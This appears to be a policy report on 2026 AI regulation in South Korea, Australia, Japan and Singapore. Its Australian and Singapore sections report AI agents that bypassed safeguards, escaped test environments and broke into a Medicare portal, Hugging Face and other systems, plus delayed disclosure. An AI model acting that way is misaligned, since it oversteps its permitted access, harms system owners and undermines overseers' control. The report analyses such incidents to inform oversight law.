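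Legislators have also found gaps in the law. Members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills to amend it between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One, from Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party and nine colleagues, would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Its sponsors consider the current law inadequate for such models. Another would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do.

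In March the ministry had set up a working group to improve the Act. BSA expected the group to consider whether computation is still a suitable threshold and who should bear the safety duty. It asked the ministry to postpone the notice until the group had finished. A delay would save companies from preparing twice but leave the duty without detailed rules for longer. By September the group had moved on to drafting amendments, ZDNet Korea reported. On 6 November the presidential AI council decided to amend the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026).

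## Australia announces mandatory duties for frontier developers, 2026

Australia turned back towards binding AI rules in July 2026, about seven months after it shelved the mandatory guardrails. An OpenAI agent had broken into a government health portal in June, but OpenAI did not tell the government until September. The break-in therefore cannot explain the July announcement, although it is usually given as the reason for the turn. It does help to explain why ministers added a proposal in November for six safety duties on frontier developers and a regulator to enforce them.

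### The July policy

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese set out the new policy in a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July. The lawyers Mansour, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *From Principles to Power Points*, call the speech the most consolidated statement of federal AI policy to date. They took it to mean that Australia wanted frontier companies to invest and would put conditions on access to its market.

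Most of the conditions concerned data centres. Under planned "Australian Standards for AI", the owners of large data centres would have to underwrite their own new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, cut their consumption when the grid needed it and use water as efficiently as possible. AI companies would also be barred from training models on the work of Australian writers, artists and journalists without the creators' control. The government expected to put the standards into law early in 2027, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*. On the day of the speech, it set up an Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) to lead the work.

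In December 2025 ministers had chosen to rely on existing law, but now they were promising a new statute and running the work from the prime minister's department. Their reasons were mainly local and didn't depend on whether a model could help someone build a weapon. People near a proposed data centre worry about their electricity bills, and musicians and journalists worry about their income.

The July policy included little on frontier safety. The government said the standards would cover AI training as well as data centres, and that companies would have to show they met requirements including "safety". But it announced no duty to test models for dangerous capabilities or report incidents. According to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), the government discussed national security mainly in terms of using AI for defence and responding to extremists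 who misuse it.

A week later, the Australian Government published its *AI Consumer safety priorities*, which includes a "digital duty of care" that would require AI companies to design their products to be safe and take steps to prevent likely harm. Ministers also planned to consult on privacy law, examine shops that use surveillance to set prices, and develop a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies. By then, the AI Safety Institute had begun testing frontier systems.

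The law researcher Henry Fraser (2026) welcomed the government's renewed energy on AI, but Strategic Analysis Australia's *Australia’s AI complacency* criticised the speech for offering "feelgood sentiments in place of credible policy". It argued that AI was undermining the national cyber agency's ability to do its job, and that Albanese had ignored the problem. As far as is publicly known, neither writer was aware that an OpenAI agent had been inside a government website four weeks earlier.

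### The Medicare incident

In June, an unreleased model that OpenAI was training bypassed safeguards and entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal during an internet research task. Services Australia, the agency that handles Medicare and welfare payments, runs the portal. EconoTimes' *Australia Proposes AI Regulator With Penalty Powers After OpenAI Portal Access* (2026) dates the incident to 18 June.

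The agent also reached three other government systems that month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), an article on a website that tracks AI incidents. The article draws on reports by the Guardian and Reuters. OpenAI learned of the incident in August and told the government in mid-September in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. Guardian Australia later reported that the company had used AI to help write the email.

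The known harm was small. The agent accessed nonpublic files as well as public ones, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026), but Albanese said there was a "clear indication" that it had not obtained anyone's personal details. The portal exists to publish Medicare statistics, so it is unlikely to hold patient records. Albanese called the implications minor but said a similar incident elsewhere could be more serious.

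The delay seems to have angered ministers at least as much as the intrusion. In a joint statement, they called the incident "unacceptable" and OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". OpenAI apologised on 29 September and acknowledged that it should have responded better.

Some of the weakness was in the government's own systems. In late September it ordered departments to urgently review the cybersecurity of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory*, guidance for federal agencies, warns that frontier AI makes old systems and known flaws more dangerous and creates a "vulnerability storm". A duty on OpenAI would not repair any of those systems, and a criminal with a capable model could use the same flaws without reporting the intrusion.

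### Could anyone prosecute OpenAI?

Several Australian AI experts called for OpenAI to be prosecuted, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Guardian reported in November that the company would not face criminal penalties. When a journalist asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

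The likely obstacle to prosecution is proving intent. Australia's basic federal hacking offence requires a person to intend to access restricted data and to know they have no permission. OpenAI says the incident was unintentional, and a court cannot convict software, so prosecutors would have had to link the intrusion to what people at the company intended and knew, or argue that its corporate culture had encouraged the crime. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said companies should never be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

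A "failure to prevent" offence would largely remove that argument. Prosecutors would need to show that a company was responsible for developing a model, that the model engaged in harmful conduct, and that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. They would not need to identify an employee who intended the harm. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024, under which a company can be guilty if someone acting for it bribes a foreign official, unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent this.

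In an AI case, the parties would probably argue about what counts as "reasonable steps". A published safety framework could help the prosecution, because a company that ignored its own framework would find it hard to call its conduct reasonable. It could also help the defence if the company had written an undemanding framework and followed it. The agent in the Medicare incident apparently took no personal information, so the law would cover that incident only if it defined "harmful conduct" broadly. Albanese did not directly say whether the incident would have breached his proposed laws.

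Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable. He said governments have tried fines, but these companies are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". The proposed offence would not satisfy him as it stands, because it applies to the company, which a court cannot imprison. The government is also considering criminal penalties for "egregious" breaches of regulation. These could apply to individual executives, but ministers have not said that they will.

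### The rapid review

The failure-to-prevent offence came from a review the government ordered after OpenAI's email. PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, published on 24 September, asked officials to consider what AI companies should report and how quickly, how agencies should share information during an incident, whether current offences and penalties were sufficient, and how to strengthen government networks. PM&C ran the review with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Office of AI, the Australian Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia.

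On 10 November, less than seven weeks later, the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all. It did not publish the findings, and Albanese suggested national security was the reason. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the report made clear that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place". Outsiders cannot check that claim, and one of the agencies that helped with the review was responsible for the portal the agent had entered.

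Three of the recommendations bear most directly on developers:

- **Recommendation 3** is to consider mandatory AI safety reporting with fixed deadlines, covering misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents.
- **Recommendation 4** is to explore ways of supporting timely reports of incidents and near misses, such as legal protection for developers that disclose them.
- **Recommendation 8** is to consider changes to criminal law, including the failure-to-prevent offence.

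"Misaligned behaviour" generally means that a model acts against its developer's intentions. A duty to report it could apply even when nobody is harmed, so it would cover the Medicare incident more easily than a law based on deaths and injuries. It could also produce many reports, because models often depart from their instructions in small ways, so the government would need to define which departures must be reported.

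Recommendations 4 and 8 could conflict. Australia already has "limited use" rules that restrict what agencies may do with information a company gives them about a cyber attack, so that the company can ask for help without giving them evidence against itself. A developer that fears prosecution for what its model did has a similar reason not to report it. The government could protect the contents of a report made promptly and punish a company that hides an incident, but it has not explained how it would combine the two.

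Accepting a recommendation to "consider" something is a weak commitment. Albanese went further in a separate announcement the same day, saying that new legislation would require frontier developers to notify the government of incidents.

### The six duties

The government was already preparing a law before it heard about the Medicare incident, but the July documents contained none of the six duties in recognisable form. The incident therefore probably changed what ministers wanted the law to do. They may already have been working on frontier duties in private, although nothing they have published shows it. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes the new measures as the government's response to the incident. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) also mentions a wider cause, a series of hacking incidents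 involving companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

The table sets each duty beside the closest of the ten guardrails that the government had proposed in 2024.

| Duty announced in November 2026 | Closest guardrail from 2024 | What the government has not settled |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain security controls throughout development and deployment | Secure the system and check its data | Which controls, and how a regulator would inspect training abroad |
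| Identify and manage serious risks from models | Find and reduce risks | Which risks are serious |
| Rapidly notify the Australian government of incidents | None; companies would have shared information with each other | The deadline and the definition of an incident |
| Allow independent evaluation of models | Conformity assessment, possibly by the developer itself | Whether it happens before release, and what follows a bad result |
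| Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks | Publish an accountability process | Whether a developer breaks the law by departing from its framework |
| Respond to updated standards and rules | None | Who writes the updates |

The fifth duty covers most of what a framework duty would, but the announcement doesn't include an explicit obligation to follow the framework. Parliament could add one in a single sentence. Without it, a company could publish an excellent plan and ignore it, and the regulator would have to find a breach of another duty in order to act.

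Independent evaluation goes further than the Californian and New York laws, which let large developers assess their own models. Officials told Information Age that the AI Safety Institute would do the evaluations. That is a large task for a small institute, which would have to compete for experts with developers that can pay far higher salaries. Prins Ralston, who heads the Australian Computer Society, asked about such experts, "Where are those people in the plan?" The society, which publishes Information Age, wants the government to set standards of competence for anyone who tests high-risk models or investigates serious incidents.

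The new regulator would enforce the duties and could impose "significant penalties", but ministers have not named an amount. EconoTimes reports that ministers define frontier AI companies as the developers of the most technologically advanced models. A company cannot tell from this definition whether the duties will apply to it. A computing threshold like California's would be clearer.

There is no bill yet. The duties are supposed to form part of the legislation announced in July, which the government expected at the time to pass early in 2027. Reuters reported in November that ministers still planned to introduce it in 2027, but EconoTimes said they had not set a date. Until parliament passes the law, OpenAI could take as long to report another such incident as it did in 2026 without breaching any of the six duties.

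### Who the duties cover

The guardrails would have covered a wide range of businesses that develop or use AI, but the six duties would apply to a handful of companies, probably all foreign. A Sydney start-up that adapts a free model for dentists should fall outside the new law unless the government defines the category far too broadly.

Banks, employers and hospitals would also avoid most of the guardrails the government planned for them in 2024. Suppose a company uses software to reject job applicants. The guardrails would have required it to manage the software's risks, ensure a person could intervene, tell applicants that AI was involved and let them challenge the result. None of the six duties would require this of the company. It must still obey discrimination and privacy law, but the government's general guidance on using AI remains voluntary.

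The government has revived the part of the 2024 proposal on frontier models, where existing law was weakest. The Medicare incident made that gap easy to explain to voters. Such a targeted rule is compatible with much of the Productivity Commission's advice, but ministers are now close to treating the most advanced models as high-risk by default, which the Commission had opposed.

The narrower scope probably made the duties easier to announce, because few of the businesses that had objected to the guardrails train frontier models. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, also told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. But the government also wants officials to test unreleased models, which is much harder for a company to accept than reporting break-ins.

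The duties announced in 2026 do not include the 2024 proposal that companies disclose potentially dangerous training runs. Unless the evaluation rules require such disclosure, officials might first learn of a powerful model when something goes wrong.

### Would American law have brought the news sooner?

OpenAI emailed the government in mid-September, about 13 weeks after the intrusion on 18 June. For at least the first six weeks, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. It then knew for two to six weeks before sending the email. A reporting deadline would have shortened only the second period, because OpenAI could not have reported the intrusion before it knew about it.

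California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If OpenAI learned of the intrusion on 1 August, its report would have been due on 16 August, a month before the email. If it learned on 31 August, the report would have been due on 15 September, about when the email arrived. New York's law, which is not yet in force, allows 72 hours, so the report would have been due on 3 September at the latest.

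Neither law would have required the developer to notify the Australian government, because developers report to US state authorities, and California's definition of an incident might not have covered this one. Australian privacy law would not have helped much, because it requires the organisation that held the data to report a breach. That rule makes sense when the intruder is a criminal, but less so when the intruder was developed by a company with a legal department and a record of what happened.

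An Australian reporting duty would therefore fill a gap, but it would need careful wording. The agent ran on a model that OpenAI had not released, so a law limited to models available to Australians would not have covered the incident that prompted it. The first duty refers to security controls "across all stages of development and deployment", which suggests that ministers want to include unreleased models.

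OpenAI's six-week delay in noticing was a monitoring problem. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had since added controls that let staff stop training if a model accesses the internet in a way it should not. Under the first duty, the regulator could require similar controls of every frontier developer. Compliance would be much harder to check than the arrival time of an email, because the training may take place in another country.

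### The parliamentary committee and its critics

In August, again before the government knew about the Medicare incident, Parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence with members from both main parties. On 12 October the committee sent Albanese early advice that was in some ways tougher than what he announced a month later, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The committee wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia.

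Experts inside a company could have found the Medicare intrusion earlier, or at least reported it once OpenAI knew, but they would be hard to place in a company based in San Francisco. The second proposal is easier to enforce because a developer needs Australia's permission to use an Australian data centre, but for the same reason it would not cover a model trained entirely in Texas.

Early access would also give the state a good deal of power. The Australian Signals Directorate steals other countries' secrets and protects Australia's own. A model that is good at finding software flaws would help with both jobs, and the agency might prefer exploiting a flaw to having the software's developer fix it. Parliament could limit what agencies may do with models they receive for safety testing. Testing at the AI Safety Institute, which has no spying role, would be less worrying.

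The committee's independence came into question. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports an accusation that the government had vetted the October letter, and one senator's concern about interference. After Kwon's appearance, Walsh wrote that it was disappointing the committee had not asked harder questions. *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026) reports that when Walsh gave evidence later that month, the deputy chair, Senator Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why he had not sent the committee any.

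The committee published its final report in late November, with more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports that the committee endorsed an AI safety regulator and proposed a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor AI. The committee also wanted AI companies to pay Australian creators whose work they use for training, with penalties for those that refuse.

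Alongside regulation, the committee supported building more data centres and training frontier models in Australia, subject to conditions on the companies and national standards for energy and water, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. It also wanted the government to reserve some computing capacity for domestic use. If a frontier developer trained models in Australia, the new regulator would have local offices and equipment to inspect, which would make the six duties easier to enforce.

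Unions had campaigned most about how employers introduce AI, and the report offered more on this than the November announcement. Workers told the committee that managers often imposed AI on them, and the committee recommended that the government encourage earlier and more genuine consultation. The recommendation would not itself require employers to consult, and none of the six duties applies to workplaces. Ministers have left the subject to a forum of government, employers and unions.

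Several technology executives called the committee's recommendations a solid start if they led to action, according to Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps*. Most of their companies sell software to businesses and would not be subject to the frontier duties, so their approval is weak evidence of how OpenAI or Anthropic would receive a bill. Simon Crow of the payroll company ADP cited research in which 44% of Australian workers used AI several times a week but only 13% expected it to improve their job responsibilities over the next year.

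## Japan drafts safety duties and penalties, 2026

In November 2026, Japan's government outlined a bill that would make providers of highly capable AI services take safety measures, report serious incidents and obey official orders or face punishment. On 20 January 2025, officials had said that the original AI bill would contain neither penalties nor orders to make improvements, according to Jiji Press's *悪質事業者名を公表 AI法案、罰則見送り* (2025). The resulting Act took full effect on 1 September 2025, and the government began revising it in October 2026.

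### The first signs of a change

While considering the bill in April and May 2025, committees of both houses of parliament adopted non-binding resolutions on how the government should apply the Act. According to One Asia Lawyers Group, they asked ministers to consider regulation if new dangers emerged that existing laws and guidelines could not handle, with stricter rules for greater risks. They also asked officials to respect trade secrets and avoid burdensome demands for information.

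In a draft revision of its AI Basic Plan in June 2026, the government highlighted the growing risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. The government proposed to respond by cooperating more closely with developers and foreign agencies. In the final plan, approved in July, it also promised to keep the Act under review.

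Penalties were under discussion by 22 October, when a new government council on AI and digital reform first met. inews24's *日, 변호사·세무사 업무 AI 도입 규제 완화 제도 정비 추진* (2026) relays a report in the newspaper Yomiuri that the government would consider fines for companies that neglected to prevent cyberattacks or defied investigations and corrective orders. On 9 November Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told an international conference on AI security that Japan was reviewing its AI Act and related rules.

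### Why guidance was no longer enough

A working group set up to review the law explained the change in an outline of 18 November, which 日本時事新聞 describes in detail. The group wrote that concern had grown since the start of 2026 about serious harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks, from terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and from AI that behaves unexpectedly.

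The government's study group had discussed these three risks before the 2025 Act, but the government lacked evidence that companies would refuse to help. The outline provides some evidence, reporting that some businesses did not cooperate with investigations under Article 16, which lets the government study AI and advise companies. The working group did not name the businesses or the investigations, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the refusals were.

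Even so, the refusals matter because the Act rests on the study group's view that rules should be binding only where the government cannot expect companies to deal with a risk voluntarily. By that test, a refusal to cooperate is a good reason to legislate, and the government could change the law without abandoning its principle.

At the working group's first meeting, on 28 October, members pointed out other weaknesses in Article 16. It deals with cases in which AI has already infringed someone's rights, and they questioned whether officials could use it to ask for reports when harm was only likely. They also noted that industry-specific laws apply close to the point of use and leave model development and testing unregulated, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026).

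The group also cited obligations that California and the European Union already impose. The largest developers now had to comply with similar rules there, which weakened the argument that Japan would be acting alone.

### From a proposal to a draft bill

George Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired the seven-member working group, which also included the head of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. Three members, Naoto Ikegai, Atsushi Okada and Keiji Tonomura, had helped write the ruling party's abandoned 2024 draft.

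At the first meeting, Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister at the Cabinet Office, said that simply choosing between stricter and looser regulation no longer suited the problem. Some members warned that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether the law covered them, and said that not every risk belonged in an AI law. Others wanted the group to consider emergency orders and immediate punishment where public safety was at stake.

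On **11 November** the group's officials proposed a way to keep the law narrow. They separated AI above a certain level of performance from all other AI, and a set of specified risks from all other risks. Only the specified risks of high-performance AI would need new binding rules, and existing laws and guidelines would deal with everything else. The proposed law had four parts:

- a duty to take safety measures
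- reports to the government
- official recommendations
- orders backed by penalties

The same day, the group heard from NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

The officials circulated a fuller outline on 18 November. It split the reporting duty in two, requiring companies to report serious harm when it happened and to answer official requests for information. It would also give Japan's AI Safety Institute a larger role. The group wrote that regulating AI development or use in general would be inappropriate, and that Japan's policy of promoting AI did not need to change.

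On **27 November** the government's AI strategy panel outlined the draft bill. Reports from the news agencies Jiji and Kyodo suggest that the outline kept the same basic scheme. It came 30 days after the working group's first meeting, whereas the study group that prepared the 2025 Act took about six months to complete the interim report on which that bill was based.

### Which companies and models the bill would cover

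The duties would apply to a service only if its AI had abilities that could play a central part in causing serious harm and people in Japan used it to a certain extent. The company's nationality would make no difference. The working group considered excluding AI built for a narrow purpose that poses little risk.

Users would not face penalties, according to IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a Kyodo report. The working group was also reluctant to impose the full duty on companies that build another developer's model into their own products. If OpenAI had already taken the required measures for a model, a Tokyo company that added that model to its accounting software would probably not have to repeat them.

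The government has not chosen a measure of performance. Officials showed the group the computing thresholds used in Europe and California. Members replied that the computation needed for a given ability would fall over time, so Japan would also need to measure what a model can do. Capabilities are a better guide to danger, but a company can count the operations in a training run more easily than it can predict how an official test will rate its model. The test of use in Japan also needs a numerical threshold. A company with many Japanese users can estimate whether it qualifies, but a developer whose model people download and run themselves may be unable to.

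### What companies would have to do

According to the Kyodo report, companies would have to make their AI refuse questions whose answers could help terrorists, such as how to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They would also have to prevent it from acting outside its permitted limits, for example by breaking into another company's servers. That example resembles the Medicare intrusion in Australia, but there is no other evidence of a link. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) adds that providers of AI with offensive hacking abilities would have to verify their users' identities.

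Compliance with a refusal rule is hard to judge because a hospital's security staff may need to ask the same question about a software flaw as a criminal would. Someone would have to decide how often a model may fail to refuse harmful requests and how many legitimate questions it may turn away, and the published outlines contain no standard for either.

The duty to report without being asked covers serious harm that has occurred. The working group wanted the government to be able to collect information when serious harm was merely likely, but officials would first have to suspect something. A company whose agent had entered a government website and done little damage might therefore not have to report it. Neither outline is known to set a deadline for reports.

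### How a case would reach a penalty

The working group called its approach "indirect" punishment. A company would commit an offence by failing to report or by disobeying the government, not simply by having poor safeguards.

| Step | Government action | Consequence for the company | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Receives incident reports and requests information | Penalty for failing to report; possibly also for a false report | Outline of 18 November; Faisal on false reports |
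| Inspection | Visits a company whose safeguards seem inadequate | Unclear | Faisal |
| Recommendation | Asks the company to improve its safeguards | Possible public naming | Outline of 18 November; Faisal on naming |
| Order | Requires the improvement | Penalty for disobeying | Outline of 18 November; Jiji and Kyodo reports on the bill |

The working group was not entirely consistent about whether companies could be penalized just for not following a recommendation. It mentioned such penalties when explaining indirect punishment, but its list of the bill's contents attaches penalties only to reporting duties and orders. Kyodo's later account supports the narrower version, in which a company that ignores a recommendation receives an order before it risks punishment.

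If a foreign developer refused to share its test results after criminals used its model to attack Japanese hospitals, the refusal itself could be an offence under the draft. If the results revealed weak safeguards, the government could recommend better ones and then order them. According to Faisal, the AI Safety Institute would use technical assessments to judge whether the safeguards were adequate.

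This sequence would keep Japan's usual method of asking first but add force to it. A cooperative company would have time to fix a problem, but the process would be slow if a model were already helping an attacker. Published accounts of the bill do not include the emergency orders that some members raised.

### The reported fine and prison term

The reported maximum penalties of 100 million yen (about $628,000) and one year in prison may be unreliable. They appear in Faisal's article on Paktechstan, a Pakistani technology news site, but not in the Jiji or Kyodo reports. The outline of 18 November left the type and size of penalties open.

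Faisal links the 100 million yen fine to businesses that disobey orders. He writes that individuals "found in violation" could face prison, but doesn't specify which duty they would have violated. He also reports that the government would penalise false reporting, but gives no separate maximum for it.

The figures are plausible because Japan's privacy law, as amended in 2020, set the same maximum fine for companies and the same maximum prison term for individuals who disobeyed an order from the privacy regulator. The drafters may have copied those provisions, in which case people could be imprisoned for defying an order but not for building an unsafe model. Only the text of the bill can confirm this inference.

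A large developer could easily afford a fine of 100 million yen, which would be about 0.006% of $10 billion in annual revenue. The fine is smaller than California's maximum for a single violation but roughly 30 times South Korea's. The possibility of prison might worry the developer's managers in Tokyo more, but it would mean little to an executive who stayed in San Francisco.

### Is this a framework duty?

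The bill's outline of 18 November includes a duty to take measures and report, but none of its five items requires a developer to write, publish or follow a safety framework. Later rules could require a written plan as proof of adequate measures, but the public might never see it.

The Japanese scheme would go further than California's in one respect, because the government could decide that a company's safeguards were inadequate and order it to improve them. California leaves the content of a framework to the developer. To use this power, Japan would need officials who understand the models well enough to challenge the company that built them.

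It is also unclear how early the duties would begin. The officials' proposal of 11 November left open how to regulate research, development and the provision of services. A week later the working group focused on companies that provide AI services, and on services that people in Japan already use. A law limited strictly to such services could miss a dangerous model that its developer was still training. The government could avoid this by applying the duties to everything a covered company develops.

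### Reaching a developer abroad

One Asia Lawyers Group notes that the 2025 Act has no explicit clause on foreign companies. The responsible minister told parliament in April 2025 that it applied to overseas businesses serving people or companies in Japan. That statement was enough for a law that asked for cooperation, but a penalty needs a clearer legal basis. The working group wrote that foreign services with enough use in Japan should naturally fall within the new rules.

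Writing a law that covers foreign AI companies is easier than enforcing it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have operations in Japan, so officials would know where to deliver an order. But an inspector who visited a Tokyo sales office would probably not find the results of tests run in California. The government would have to punish the parent company for withholding those results, or the local company for failing to obtain them.

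The bill would be harder to enforce against a developer with no office in Japan. Japan's Companies Act already requires foreign companies that do continuous business in the country to register and appoint a representative, and in 2022 the government pressed large technology companies to comply. The new bill could include a similar requirement for AI developers, as South Korea's law does, but no such provision appears in the published accounts. Without one, Japan would have mostly commercial options, such as warning customers, keeping the product out of government offices or seeking to restrict access to it.

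These measures would not work well for models that anyone can download. Working group members asked what to do about such models when their developers are unknown. People who run copies of these models may count only as users, whom the bill would exempt.

Members also warned that a law the government could not enforce abroad would burden Japanese companies and spare their foreign competitors. IT之家's *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施* (2026), another summary of a Kyodo report, listed the treatment of American developers among the unresolved problems.

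### Removing rules at the same time

While it drafted these duties, the government kept removing rules that slow the use of AI. In June, then digital minister Hisashi Matsumoto warned that Japan could become an "AI colony" if it fell behind (Stanciuc, *Japan risks becoming an 'AI colony', its digital minister warns*, 2026). He was defending a bill that eased the rules on consent for using personal data. Parliament passed it on 10 July, with stronger safeguards against misuse (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development*, 2026).

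The council that discussed fines in October also planned to let AI do more of the work that Japanese law reserves for licensed lawyers and tax accountants. In late November, the Regulatory Reform Promotion Council began discussing barriers to AI and self-driving vehicles, with recommendations due around May 2027, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*. Ziegler (2026) reported on 5 December in *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* that the government intended to review more than 16,000 laws and rules to clear the way for AI.

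These efforts conflict with the penalties less than they first appear to, because the rules under review mostly restrict people who want to use AI, such as an accountant or a bus operator, while the new duties would fall on a few companies that supply the most capable models. Seven members of the Regulatory Reform Promotion Council had made a similar argument in June in *成長戦略の実現に向けた AI 時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見* (Ochiai, Nakamuro and colleagues, 2026). They called for "modernising" regulation, which could mean new or stricter rules where the risk justified them.

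The two programmes could still conflict. If a lawyer no longer has to check an AI system's advice, the system's reliability matters more, but the bill's duties concern terrorism and cyberattacks, not bad legal advice. On 24 November, a government panel began separate discussions on liability for harm caused by AI, according to Nippon.com's *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026).

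### What companies, lawyers and parties want

Anthropic told the working group that voluntary efforts by developers were not enough. It supported binding rules for frontier developers, including incident reports and a risk report every six months. It also wanted countries to accept one another's evaluations, and Japan to count reports under the Hiroshima process towards any legal duty. Parliament's committees had asked for much the same treatment of the Hiroshima reports in 2025. Anthropic already has to publish a framework in California, so a compatible Japanese law would add relatively little to its obligations.

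Google was more cautious, asking the government to avoid duties that apply before release and to limit incident reports to cases such as those that had caused serious damage in Japan. Limiting reports would reduce needless paperwork, but officials would learn little from near misses. SB Intuitions, an AI company in the SoftBank group, wanted protection for trade secrets and rules that were equally effective against foreign competitors. The Cabinet Office did not publish the submissions from OpenAI and Sakana AI.

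The outline of 18 November met many of these requests. It promised compatibility with foreign rules, care with trade secrets and no duplicate reporting. But it kept the government's power to request information before harm occurs, and went further than Google wanted by allowing orders about safety measures.

Smaller companies may have less time to respond. In June the Japan Association of New Economy (2026), a business group, complained in *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* that the government had allowed less than a week for comments on the draft Basic Plan. The group asked for about a month and said it had made the same complaint about the government's AI guidelines.

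In August, two months before the working group met, One Asia Lawyers Group described the 2025 Act as a bridgehead for stricter regulation. The working group's published minutes do not attribute remarks to individual members, so they do not show whether the three people who wrote the 2024 draft argued for their old proposals.

The ruling Liberal Democratic Party had moved in a similar direction in May. A heading in its *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026) calls for a shift from the strictness of regulation to the "design of trust". The phrase fits a narrow safety law but does not commit the party to penalties. The committee resolutions of 2025 indicate that parliament was willing to consider regulation, though its members had not yet seen this bill.

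### What remains undecided

The government planned to publish its full reform proposals by the end of 2026, according to Kyodo. It aimed to finish the bill afterwards and submit it to parliament. Jiji gives no date for the submission, but Faisal reports that it will happen in the 2027 ordinary session, which usually opens in January.

Before then, officials must decide the performance threshold, the required number of users, the penalties and what the AI Safety Institute may demand from a developer. If the bill lets the institute examine private models, the government can check a developer's safety claims itself. Otherwise, it will often have to rely on evidence the developer chose to provide when deciding whether to issue an order.

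## Singapore studies stronger safeguards, September to December 2026

While Australia and Japan prepared binding duties for frontier developers, Singapore's ministers called for international rules, asked developers to share information and said they were studying stronger safeguards. By early December they had not announced a bill, a consultation on one or a timetable.

### The aviation comparison

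In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. In August, Meta reported a similar break-in, and in September, Anthropic disclosed four. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down.

Five days later Josephine Teo, now minister for digital development and information, wrote on LinkedIn that AI would need "similar set-ups" to those in civil aviation "in time to come", according to Lee's *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (2026). Australia had not yet revealed the Medicare incident, so the incident cannot have prompted her post.

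Teo pointed to the "hundreds, if not thousands of standards and regulations" that keep passengers safe (AsiaOne, *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation*, 2026). But she did not propose a law, and said safeguards for advanced AI were still taking shape and needed more research. For now, Singapore would develop tests, get better at evaluating advanced models and give organisations practical guidance. It was already doing this through AI Verify, the Model Frameworks and its AI Safety Institute.

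Taken literally, her comparison supports something much stricter than a framework duty. A manufacturer must convince a regulator that a new aircraft model is safe before it carries passengers, but a developer can release an AI model in Singapore without anyone's permission. Aviation also shows that a small country can regulate products it does not make. Singapore relies heavily on foreign regulators to certify airliners, but in March 2019 its own aviation authority suspended Boeing 737 MAX flights a day before the American regulator did.

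### The proposal to the United Nations

On 24 September Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Teo's ministry, said countries did not have to regulate AI in the same way. He said they should agree on how to evaluate models, when to require extra safeguards and how to report incidents, according to Lee's *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026). Tan wanted safeguards to increase once an evaluation showed that a system had crossed an important capability threshold, as they do under a safety framework. He left open whether any government should make this compulsory.

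That week, Singapore joined the European Union and about 20 other countries in a declaration led by Finland and Norway. The declaration calls for binding government oversight of frontier models in place of corporate self-regulation, according to Garekar's *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026). Singapore's own AI frameworks are voluntary, which makes its support notable, although the oversight it endorsed would be international.

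Foreign minister Vivian Balakrishnan raised the idea at the UN General Assembly on 26 September. He said countries should "explore all options", including a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. He said they might also need an institution to set common technical standards, as the International Telecommunication Union does for telecoms. He called for rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on autonomous systems and ways to intervene when they go wrong. These requirements would fall mainly on developers. He thought it was too late to halt development because of superpower rivalry and the money at stake.

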